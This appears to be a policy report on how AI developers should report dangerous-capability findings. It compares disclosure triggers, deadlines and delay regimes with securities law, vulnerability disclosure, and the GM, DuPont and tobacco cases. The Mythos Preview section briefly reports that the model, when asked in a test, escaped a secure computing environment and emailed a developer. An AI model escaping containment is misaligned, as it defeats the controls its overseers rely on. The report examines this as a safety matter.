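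Anthropic called the decision a "precautionary and provisional action". One reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how a model that had reached the ASL-3 level differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. The difference was small for users, who got the same protections either way, but it could determine whether a disclosure deadline started to run. If Anthropic had been required to report within four business days of determining that a model had crossed a threshold, the deadline would not have started, because the company had made no such determination. If the duty had also covered cases the company could not rule out, the deadline would have started before the release, on the day its decision-makers concluded that they could not rule it out.

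Anthropic told the public on the day of release. Its caution is also a reason to avoid a trigger that is too narrow or too harsh. If the deadline starts only when a developer definitely concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer can take precautions for months without reporting. But a developer that wants to stay quiet has a reason to delay stronger safeguards if adopting them automatically starts the deadline.

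### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer's model scores high on a biological weapons test on day 0, a Tuesday. Staff reproduce the result on day 9, a safety committee decides on day 20 that the model has crossed the threshold, and the company releases the model on day 45. The table gives the last day to report under four possible triggers and three time limits, assuming no public holidays and not counting the day of the trigger.

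| Trigger | Deadline starts | 72 hours | Four business days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 15 |
| Confirmation | Day 9 | Day 12 | Day 15 | Day 24 |
| Formal decision | Day 20 | Day 23 | Day 24 | Day 35 |
| Release | Day 45 | Day 48 | Day 51 | Day 60 |

The due date depends more on the trigger than on the time limit. Changing the trigger can move it by 45 days, while changing the limit moves it by at most 12. A developer that must report within 15 days of the first evidence would have to do so by day 15, while one that must report within 72 hours of the formal decision would have until day 23.

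The 72-hour limit in New York's law runs from the developer's determination, and the 15-day limit in California's runs from discovery. If those laws covered this finding, and the first high score counted as discovery, California's report would be due first even though its limit is five times as long.

Under a rule modelled on Item 1.05, the report would be due on day 24 if the committee also decided on day 20 that the finding was material. If lawyers or executives had to decide materiality separately, the report would be due later. Under the EU's current approach, the developer would have to publish as soon as possible after day 20 if the committee's decision was the final event. Before June 2026, the repeated result on day 9 might have been inside information that the company had to publish, unless the company qualified for a delay.

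None of the release-based deadlines would require the company to report before customers could use the model. If the company cancelled the release, it would never have to report.

### How developers could game each trigger

A deadline that starts with the first evidence discourages developers from looking for it. They could test late, give the model only a few attempts, or test a version that refuses dangerous requests. They could also report every doubtful score, which would comply with the rule but hide a serious finding among dozens of weak ones.

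If the deadline starts only once a result is confirmed, a developer could avoid starting it by not repeating a worrying test. It could also change the tasks each time and describe every high score as a first result, or keep testing until it got a low score and then call the evidence mixed. In the 40-task example, a model with a true success rate of 55% would have about a 50% chance of scoring below the threshold at least once in three rounds.

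A deadline that runs from a formal decision is easier to check, because committees keep minutes, but the developer chooses when the committee meets and what it decides. The developer can ask for another study, or adopt safeguards and leave the question open. The SEC's ban on unreasonable delay would help if managers had plainly postponed a meeting. It would be harder to enforce against a committee that wanted more evidence, since the test results may really be unclear.

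One remedy is to limit how long a developer can take to decide. Suppose a developer had 14 days from the first high score to reach a conclusion, and then had to report within four business days even if it was still undecided. In the timeline, the report would be due on day 20, however late the committee met. Some reports would be false alarms, and the developer would have to correct them later, as companies do when they amend a Form 8-K.

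Release is the easiest trigger for outsiders to verify and perhaps the easiest to avoid, because a developer can keep the model for its own use. Anthropic's staff already work with unreleased models such as Model 2. A developer that got most of a model's benefit by using it in its own research might never release it, and the deadline would then never start to run.

A developer could avoid the triggers based on evidence, confirmation and a decision by not testing at all, and it could then truthfully say that it had found nothing. The 14-day limit would not help, because there would be no first score. Matrixx's investors made a similar complaint about the missing studies of its cold remedy.

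A rule could prevent this by fixing when developers must test, for example before staff start using a model and again after a set amount of further training. It could also treat a missed test as a finding, much as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy treated an inconclusive one. The EU AI Act's two-week notice avoids the problem because it depends on computing power instead of tests, but it gives regulators little idea of what a model can do. Regulators could learn more from scheduled tests if the rule also set a minimum number of attempts and required testers to give the model the tools a capable attacker would use.

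## Delayed and staged disclosure

Publishing a finding quickly can do harm if attackers learn of a weakness before anyone has fixed it. US securities law, EU market law and software security customs all allow delays, but differ in who may approve them and how long they can last. Software security also relies on staged disclosure, in which the finder first tells a few parties, such as a government or the companies that can fix the flaw, and later the public.

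### Reasons to wait

Announcing that a model has a dangerous ability can show attackers what is possible, even if the developer leaves out the methods. An attacker who learns that AI can break into a certain kind of system knows that looking for a way to do it is worth the effort, and a foreign intelligence service learns whose model to steal. This is a good reason to withhold methods, and sometimes to keep the whole finding from the public for a while, but not to keep it from a government agency that can protect secrets and help defenders prepare.

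Secrecy also loses its value over time, because other people may make the same discovery. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody does, the chance that nobody has is 73% after three months and 28% after a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated in 2017 that somebody else independently found 15% to 20% of the software flaws they studied within a year. The research institute RAND studied a private stock of flaws the same year and put the figure at about 6%. Both estimates predate AI models that can search for flaws, so the rate is probably much higher now.

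A developer may also want to wait because early results can be wrong, as in the previous section's 40-task example. False alarms can move share prices and lead people to take expensive precautions, and after several of them people may ignore a real warning. These risks justify taking a few days or weeks to repeat a test before telling the public. In the meantime, the developer can send a provisional report to an agency, which can wait for the second result before acting. OpenAI even told the public about Astra while its conclusion was still tentative.

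When the danger is to software, probably the best reason for delay is that defenders may need time to make repairs. This justifies telling the people who can fix the flaw first and withholding the details from everyone else until they have fixed it. But this reason applies only if somebody can fix the problem fairly soon. If a model can help design a new pathogen, no company can issue a repair in 90 days. Health agencies would need years to develop treatments, which is a reason to tell them early.

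Finally, announcing a model that can automate much of AI research could prompt competitors to shorten their safety tests to catch up. That risk would justify withholding the methods, and perhaps the scores. It is a weak argument for complete secrecy, because competitors may hear about the model anyway through rumours or staff who change jobs, and because a company can easily confuse the public's interest in a slower race with its own interest in staying ahead. A race may also last for years, so this argument gives no clear point at which the delay should end.

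None of these arguments justifies withholding the finding from everyone outside the company. A developer might still object that the agency it tells could leak the finding or want to use the capability itself. That worry is reasonable, especially about an intelligence agency, but it concerns which agency should receive the report.

### The US Attorney General's power to postpone a report

A listed company that suffers a material cyberattack can normally postpone its four-day report only if the Attorney General concludes that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing before the report is due.

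The first delay can last up to 30 days from the due date, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more on the same grounds. In extraordinary circumstances, a final extension can add up to 60 days, only for national security reasons. To delay disclosure beyond these 120 days, the company needs an exemption from the SEC.

The Justice Department explained in guidelines of December 2023 that a company can delay disclosure only if the disclosure itself would be dangerous, however severe the attack. A delay might be justified if the attackers used a technique with no well-known defence, or if publicity would undermine repairs to critical infrastructure. The company must request the delay through the FBI immediately after deciding that the attack is material.

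Such cases should be rare because companies can leave dangerous details out of the report. The SEC does not require technical information about a company's defences or weaknesses if disclosing it would hinder the company's response. A company therefore has to consider a less detailed report before it asks for a delay.

AT&T was the first company known to have received a disclosure delay. It learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have stolen its call records. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June, and AT&T filed its report on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim. Its customers did not know about the theft for most of that time. The government gave only general reasons for the delays, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were justified.

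The reasons are clearer in the case of F5, whose equipment manages internet traffic for many large organisations. On 9 August 2025, F5 discovered that hackers working for a foreign state had taken some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. The department approved a delay on 12 September. F5 disclosed the attack and released fixes on 15 October, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to install them within days. An earlier announcement would have alerted other attackers to the existence of flaws that customers could not yet fix.

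This power does not extend to threshold findings because the four-day rule does not cover them. A similar clause for AI could use the same test (whether publication would add to the danger) and the same successive limits.

### The EU's conditions for delay

In the EU, the company decides for itself. Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation lets it delay publishing inside information, on its own responsibility, if it meets three conditions:

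- Immediate publication would probably harm the company's legitimate interests.
- The delay does not mislead the public. Since 5 June 2026, the test has been whether the withheld information contrasts with the company's latest public communication on the same matter.
- The company can keep the information confidential.

Guidance from the EU's securities regulator gives examples of legitimate interests, such as ongoing merger talks and an invention the company has not yet patented. A developer could argue that publishing a finding would help thieves target its model. But the first condition covers only the company's own interests, so it would not clearly allow a delay if publication would endanger the public without harming the company.

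The second condition depends on what the company has already said. If a developer had recently announced that its models were below its threshold for biological weapons, it could not delay disclosing that a model had crossed that threshold. A developer that had never discussed the subject could delay more easily. The American rule on half-truths also leaves more freedom to companies that have said less.

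Confidentiality is the strictest of the three conditions in practice. If a rumour is accurate enough to show that the information has leaked, the company must publish it as soon as possible, whatever its reason for the delay.

The regulation sets no maximum delay and does not require advance permission. After publishing, the company must tell the national regulator that it delayed and explain how it met the conditions, although some countries require the explanation only on request. If the information stops being price-sensitive before the company publishes it, the company does not have to report the delay. A developer that found a dangerous capability and then abandoned the model might therefore never have to explain why it did not disclose the finding.

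Banks face tighter rules when they want to delay news that could destabilise the financial system. The regulator must consent and review at least weekly whether the reasons for delay still apply. This seems a better model for AI than the ordinary EU rule, because it also concerns harm to people outside the company.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software security researchers have an established procedure for staged disclosure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to release a fix, and then publishes. The usual limit is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has applied that limit since 2014. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days.

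The deadline applies even if the maker hasn't finished the repair. Project Zero allows up to 14 extra days if the repair is nearly ready, but only seven days in total if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, in which case secrecy mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

Deadlines seem to speed up repairs. Google's Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Vendors exceeded both the deadline and the grace period for only one flaw in 2021. These are Google's own figures, mostly about large companies with strong security teams, and the teams may have become faster for other reasons.

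Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared software flaws before and after publication in a broader sample. At any given moment, vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once a flaw was public. Publication may not explain the whole difference, because vendors may have hurried to patch flaws that would have attracted attention anyway.

Publishing a flaw is risky even when a repair is ready. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that repairing a previously unknown flaw led to a spike in attacks, which then declined. Attackers can learn from a repair where the flaw was, and users who are slow to install the repair remain exposed.

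In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it discloses that a flaw exists before it discloses the details. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the maker's name, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. Attackers learn very little from this, while customers can see that a repair is due and ask about it.

An AI developer could give similar notice of a threshold finding by publishing the date it told an agency and the date by which it will say more. The comparison with software flaws is weaker on repair, because a software maker can remove a flaw in its own product, while a dangerous model may threaten thousands of systems with different owners. The developer can strengthen its model's safeguards, but this would not protect those systems from a rival's model with the same ability.

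### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used this kind of staging in 2026 for a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. There was no cyber threshold for the model to cross, but Anthropic faced much the same choice about whom to tell.

According to Anthropic's system card, staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) recounts that the public first learned of the model at the end of March, from a leak reported by Fortune. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. EU market law did not apply to Anthropic, then a private American company, but if it had, the leak would probably have ended any lawful delay in disclosure.

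Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and browser. When staff asked it in a test to try to escape from a secure computing environment, it succeeded and emailed one of its developers. The company decided not to release the model to the public. Instead, its Project Glasswing programme gave access to selected organisations that run or supply important systems, so that they could find and repair flaws first. Forrest writes that the programme grew from about 20 organisations to 150.

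Anthropic also said it was working with the federal government because attackers could use the model against American infrastructure. Forrest gives no date for the first briefing, so it is unclear whether officials learned of the model's abilities in February, when staff started using it, or closer to the announcement.

The public therefore knew in April what the model could do but could not use it. Anthropic also withheld the details of unrepaired flaws, which it said made up more than 99% of those the model had found. Announcing the capability served the purposes of delay better than silence would have, because organisations outside the programme could prepare for a wave of repairs. They were still at a disadvantage, since partners had two months to search their own systems with the model before Anthropic released a version with stronger safeguards on 9 June.

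For some of the flaws it withheld, Anthropic published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document about the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the document, but anyone who later sees the document can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. Anthropic promised to publish each document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. Anthropic could then prove that it had known of the flaw in April, without having helped anyone exploit it in the meantime.

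### The cryptographic weaknesses

In December 2026, the public learned of discoveries about cryptography that developers and officials had kept secret for some time. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and shows who sent them.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the developers had begun private talks with the Trump administration in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They spoke to the NSA, which breaks codes and protects government systems, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models.

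The administration asked the companies to pause this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic paused in October and Google in November, and that OpenAI also paused. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions.

The official notices came on Wednesday 2 December. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They added that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

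Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call that night. Some outsiders already knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" but could not yet give all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

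The next day, Bitcoin, which depends on the older cryptography, fell by about 13% to as little as $50,926, its lowest price since August 2024. In Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026), an analyst at the investment firm Coinshares attributes much of the selling to the NSA's call. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Anyone briefed in advance could have profited by trading on the news, which is a reason to brief few people in the first stage of a disclosure and to keep that stage short.

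On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said that they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

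The statement was partly meant to clear up confusion. On 30 November, two days before the notices, Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the NSA's advice to that research, but the companies said the two were unrelated. Readers who made the same connection might have concluded that the newer methods, which the NSA wanted everyone to adopt, were the unsafe ones.

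*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. One US official said that people did not have to hoard food. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected other algorithms in current use. A sentence in the first notice naming the safe family of methods would have prevented some of the confusion without helping an attacker.

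### Whether the companies reported promptly

Nobody outside the companies and the government can check whether the companies told the government "promptly". Anthropic and OpenAI said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They may have told the government within two days of finding the weaknesses or after two months.

The press reports allow only a rough estimate of how long the public then waited. If the companies reported the weaknesses during the summer, between late June and late September, the wait was about 10 to 23 weeks. It could have been shorter, because the talks that began in the summer may at first have been about the models' general progress in mathematics rather than the weaknesses. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

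Withholding the methods is easy to defend, but the case for withholding the dates is weaker. A detailed history might show rivals how quickly the models are improving, but the number of days between a confirmed discovery and the first report to the government would reveal much less, and is needed to judge whether the companies acted promptly.

Delay also had a drawback in this case. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a notice in which the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Each month of silence therefore let them collect another month of messages from organisations that might have switched sooner to post-quantum encryption, which already existed.

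Officials also could not have waited until the move to post-quantum cryptography was complete. Federal agencies have until 2030 to finish it, and Google's target is 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. A 90-day delay would have ended long before any of these dates, and secrecy until 2030 would have left most organisations with no reason to hurry. Publishing a warning while withholding the methods was probably the right choice, though the warning could have been clearer.

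Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, during the reported pause. The weaknesses were in cryptography used across the internet, and may have mattered little to Anthropic's own value. But a listed developer must still decide whether its investors need to know something that an agency has asked it to keep secret. SEC rules keep classified information out of filings, but an agency's request does not by itself make information classified. The Attorney General can postpone only reports of cyberattacks on the company.

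### Slowing the research as well as the disclosure

Some officials want to limit the research itself. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Each new result gives thieves more to steal, and developers are largely responsible for their own security.

According to Geo News, the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a requirement that the agency see significant code-breaking findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules. Altman said it was right for officials to decide "who sees what when".

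Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, distinguishes disclosing discoveries cautiously from slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She considers responsible disclosure essential, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect systems already in use. But she notes that cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. She thinks slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, since nobody can assume these will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on them.

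Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, similarly told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, leaving them unable to read it.

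Goldwasser's argument is strongest against a long pause. If a rival made the same discovery independently 90 days after the December notices, even Anthropic and OpenAI might still need another four months to move their own systems. Stopping American research would not delay this rival, though it would delay one that relied on stealing or copying American results. The officials therefore have a better case for tighter security and a brief pause while companies put it in place.

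A pause could also prevent the findings that a disclosure rule is meant to reveal. The companies said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do. If a pause stopped those tests too, a developer could train a more capable model and have nothing to report.

### Keeping a delay from becoming indefinite

A company that wants to stay silent can nearly always find a reason to wait longer. This is harder when someone outside the company has to approve the delay, when the delay has an end date, and when the public eventually gets a record of it.

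| Arrangement | Who approves the delay | When it ends | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's clause | Attorney General | At most 120 days after the report was due, unless the SEC grants more | Public report to the SEC |
| EU rule for most companies | The company | No fixed limit; ends if the secret leaks | Public announcement; notice of the delay to the regulator |
| EU rule for banks | The regulator, with weekly reviews | When the reasons no longer apply | Public announcement |
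| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | The person who found the flaw | Usually 90 days | Published details of the flaw |
| Flaws found by Mythos Preview and hashed by Anthropic | Anthropic | At most 135 days after reporting the flaw | Documents that match the published hashes |
| Cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 | The companies, in consultation with the government | None announced | None announced |

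The outside decision-maker needs some independence. The NSA has the expertise to judge a cryptographic discovery, but it also breaks codes, so it may benefit if a weakness stays secret. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models, and sometimes slows them, more than the public knows. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the government had handled the encryption problem sensibly. A second body whose main job is defence, such as CISA, could review any delay that the NSA wanted to extend.

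An end date should not force a developer to publish something that is still dangerous, but it can require a new decision on whether to extend the delay. The Attorney General's clause requires such a decision after 30 days and again after 60, with stricter grounds for the last extension. If the method is still dangerous when the final limit expires, the developer can disclose that the finding exists and keep the method secret.

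During the Second World War, physicists censored their own work but kept a record that could be made public later. From 1940, American scientists sent sensitive papers on nuclear fission to journals, which recorded the date each one arrived and delayed publication. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted a report on the discovery of plutonium in January 1941, and the *Physical Review* printed it in 1946 with the original date. The secrecy was imperfect, because the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

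Anthropic and OpenAI could use a similar method to let others check whether they reported discoveries to the government "promptly". They could publish a hash of a dated log of their discoveries now, and release the log itself once most organisations have moved to the newer cryptography. The hash would prove only that the log existed by the day the hash was published. The companies could have entered false dates before then, so the government would also have to release its own record of when each report arrived.

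## What happens when dangers are concealed

Delaying disclosure can give people time to repair a weakness, but it can also leave others exposed to a danger that only the company knows about. Earlier disclosure prevents harm if somebody inside the company knows enough about the danger to report it and the people they tell can act in time. General Motors' faulty ignition switch meets both conditions fairly clearly, and DuPont's contamination of drinking water probably does. There is much less evidence about AI, although in 2026 one developer's disclosure prompted another to look for similar break-ins, and it found three.

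### General Motors' ignition switch

In February 2002, Ray DeGiorgio, an engineer at General Motors (GM), approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. GM put it in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. Changing the switch would have delayed production, and DeGiorgio told nobody that it was substandard, according to Fortune (2014). A heavy keyring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position, shutting off the engine, power steering, and airbags.

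CBS News' *Engineer's "switch from hell" began GM recall woes* reports that a Cobalt stalled on a GM test track in 2004 when the driver's knee grazed the key fob. The engineers considered stalling an annoyance for customers. According to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*, they did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags, although other people at GM already knew this. GM's employees had the information needed to see that the defect was deadly, but nobody had put it together.

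In December 2005, GM advised dealers to tell owners whose cars lost power to take heavy items off their keyrings. The bulletin avoided the word "stall". The next year DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which confused colleagues who later tried to work out why only the older cars had the problem. An engineer discovered the change in 2013 by taking switches apart. He was working for the family of Brooke Melton, a nurse who had died in a Cobalt three years earlier.

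By the spring of 2012, GM officials knew that the switch had caused fatal accidents, according to Courthouse News. *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* records GM's admission that from then until about February 2014 it failed to disclose the defect to the public or to its federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). GM then recalled 2.59 million cars.

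GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. It considered circumstantial evidence because it is hard to prove years later that an ignition switch caused a crash. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015. AP's *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* linked the switches to at least 169.

A carmaker must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. GM's recall committee made its decision on Friday 31 January 2014, and the company notified NHTSA on Friday 7 February. The report was on time if counted from the committee's decision, but NHTSA thought GM had known enough to report long before then. In May, GM admitted that it had reported late and paid $35 million, the maximum penalty at the time.

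In September 2015, GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to avoid prosecution for wire fraud and for concealing the defect from NHTSA. It also accepted an independent monitor to oversee how it reported safety problems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. It set aside another $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits. Prosecutors charged no employees.

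Investigators disagreed about whether GM had hidden the defect deliberately. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM paid to investigate, found incompetence and neglect "but not a cover-up", according to the Washington Examiner's *Highlights from General Motors investigation*. Prosecutors called GM's conduct a scheme to conceal. Both may be right about different years, since the conduct GM admitted to began in 2012 and most of the confusion Valukas described came earlier.

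Earlier disclosure would probably have saved lives. Owners could have taken everything but the car key off their keyrings the day they heard, and a better switch would have cost GM less than a dollar per car. Disclosure would not have saved everyone, because many owners ignore recalls. NHTSA also missed a chance to act. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating why airbags in these cars were not inflating, but the agency decided not to.

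Crashes linked to the switch go back to 2005, so most of the deaths probably occurred before the period when, by its own admission, GM concealed the defect. A duty to report that began only when GM formally recognised a safety defect would have come too late for those victims. They needed a rule that made the company report the early evidence, or at least show it to someone who could understand what it meant.

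### DuPont and the duty to report a substantial risk

GM's deadline concerned a defect in cars that people were already driving. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 contains a duty closer to the AI question, because a finding can trigger it without an accident. Under section 8(e), a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. A study in rats can be enough, even if no person has fallen ill. The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog, gives the reporting period as 30 days.

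Under its guidance, the EPA decides whether a risk is substantial by considering how serious the effect would be and how likely it is. American courts weigh the same two factors when they decide whether an uncertain event is material, but they ask what a reasonable investor would think of it. Section 8(e) covers injury to anyone, regardless of the effect on the company's profits. The EPA also considers a company to have information as soon as an employee who can appreciate its significance has it, so managers can't postpone the deadline by not holding a meeting.

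DuPont began using the chemical PFOA to make Teflon in 1951. In 1981 it found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers at its plant in Washington, West Virginia, and learned that at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. By the mid-1980s DuPont had detected the chemical in nearby public water supplies, and by 1991 it knew that the concentration exceeded its own guideline for community exposure. The EPA received much of this information only in 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle had died near one of its landfills.

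In 2004, the EPA alleged that DuPont had repeatedly failed between June 1981 and March 2001 to report what it knew. The maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day of delay through January 1997 and $27,500 a day after that, so a single failure lasting the whole period could in theory have cost about $180 million. DuPont settled the eight counts, seven of them for failing to report substantial-risk information, in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid $10.25 million, then the largest administrative penalty in the EPA's history, and promised $6.25 million for environmental projects, according to Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*.

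The EPA said in a memorandum on the settlement that missing reports make it harder to protect people from a chemical. It later ordered DuPont to provide clean water to households near the plant whose supply contained too much C8, and in 2017 it lowered the limit that triggered this to 70 parts per trillion. The EPA based these orders partly on information it had gathered through the settlement, which gives some support to its claim.

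People near the plant drank contaminated water for decades, and filters can remove most C8, so an earlier report would probably have reduced their exposure. A panel of scientists, set up under a separate settlement with residents, studied about 69,000 people and in 2011 and 2012 found probable links between C8 and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. It is harder to say how many illnesses an earlier report would have prevented, because these conditions also have other causes and regulators might have been slow to act on a report in 1981. The EPA did not set a national limit for C8 in drinking water until 2024.

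The duty to report also depends on companies recognising which of their findings they must report. In 1991, the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files for information they should have reported, and companies sent in more than 10,000 overdue studies and reports. In 2006, months after its settlement, DuPont told the EPA that it had failed to submit toxicity studies on rats, according to Reliable Plant. Many of the missing reports may have seemed unimportant to the people who filed them away, since "substantial risk" is a vague standard. But so many omissions suggest that a duty to report needs regular audits.

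A similar duty for AI could require a developer to report any test result that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The duty would not clearly apply if the developer concluded only that it could not rule this out, as OpenAI first did with Astra. Section 8(e) also does not require a company to look for dangers, although the EPA can order tests under another part of the act.

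### The tobacco companies

Tobacco is a more famous case of concealment, but it is harder to use as evidence about disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states that cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly emphasised doubt. One executive wrote that "Doubt is our product". In 1966 the companies had to print a warning on their packets, but they had lobbied for a single mild line. Their 1998 settlement with state and territorial attorneys general required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

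Bommasani and colleagues believe that stronger warnings could have changed smokers' behaviour more. This is plausible, but independent studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, so the public could learn of the danger without the companies' files. The companies did more damage by disputing published evidence than by withholding their own, so a duty to report internal findings would have addressed only part of the problem. The *California Report* also cautions that AI developers may not share the tobacco companies' motives.

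### Measuring the effect of disclosure

Case histories tend to cover disasters, so they don't show how often silence does no harm. Statistical studies of data breaches give a better sense of the typical benefit of disclosure, which seems real but modest.

Between 2002 and 2009, most US states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Because the states acted at different times, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

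The data came from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. Many victims never complain, and a notice might prompt some to do so, making the laws look less effective than they were. An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. A 6.1% reduction would still be worthwhile if notices are cheap, but its small size suggests that most victims can do little with a warning that arrives after the theft.

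Delay also gives people who know the secret a chance to profit. In *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Mitts and Talley found unusually heavy trading in options on hacked companies' shares before the public knew of the breaches, compared with similar companies that had not announced a breach. They could not identify the traders, who could have been employees, the hackers or investors who had noticed clues. They also studied only breaches that eventually became public.

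In *The 8-K Trading Gap* (2015), Cohen, Jackson and Mitts examined trades that insiders at more than 4,000 companies made between an important event and the Form 8-K that reported it. On average, these trades earned about 0.4% more than would normally be expected. The gain per trade was small, but it came within days and across thousands of trades, so luck is an unlikely explanation, although an average cannot show that any particular insider broke the law.

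These two studies suggest that even a short, legitimate delay before an AI developer publishes a threshold finding gives insiders a chance to trade on it. Shortening a four-day deadline to two days would leave much of that opportunity. Enforcing the existing ban on insider trading would address the problem more directly.

Companies also seem to choose which breaches to hide. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and about 3.6% if the company had withheld it. Investors may have been punishing the secrecy, but the paper's explanation is that managers withheld the more serious attacks. If so, voluntary disclosures make the average attack look milder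 than it is, and voluntary reports about AI models may give the same impression.

### When disclosure does harm or does nothing

The strongest evidence of harm from disclosure comes from software flaws. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited flaws before anyone had announced them, and identified 18 such flaws. Attackers had used them in secret for an average of 312 days, but after disclosure the number of attacks rose, in some cases by a factor of 100,000.

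The two results support different policies. Attackers used the flaws in secret for a long time, so keeping quiet did not protect the first victims, whom the attackers may have chosen carefully. The surge in attacks after disclosure shows that publishing details can spread a method from a few skilled attackers to many others. Telling the software's maker first helps with both problems. The sample was small and contained only flaws that someone eventually found, so the true average period of secret use could be longer.

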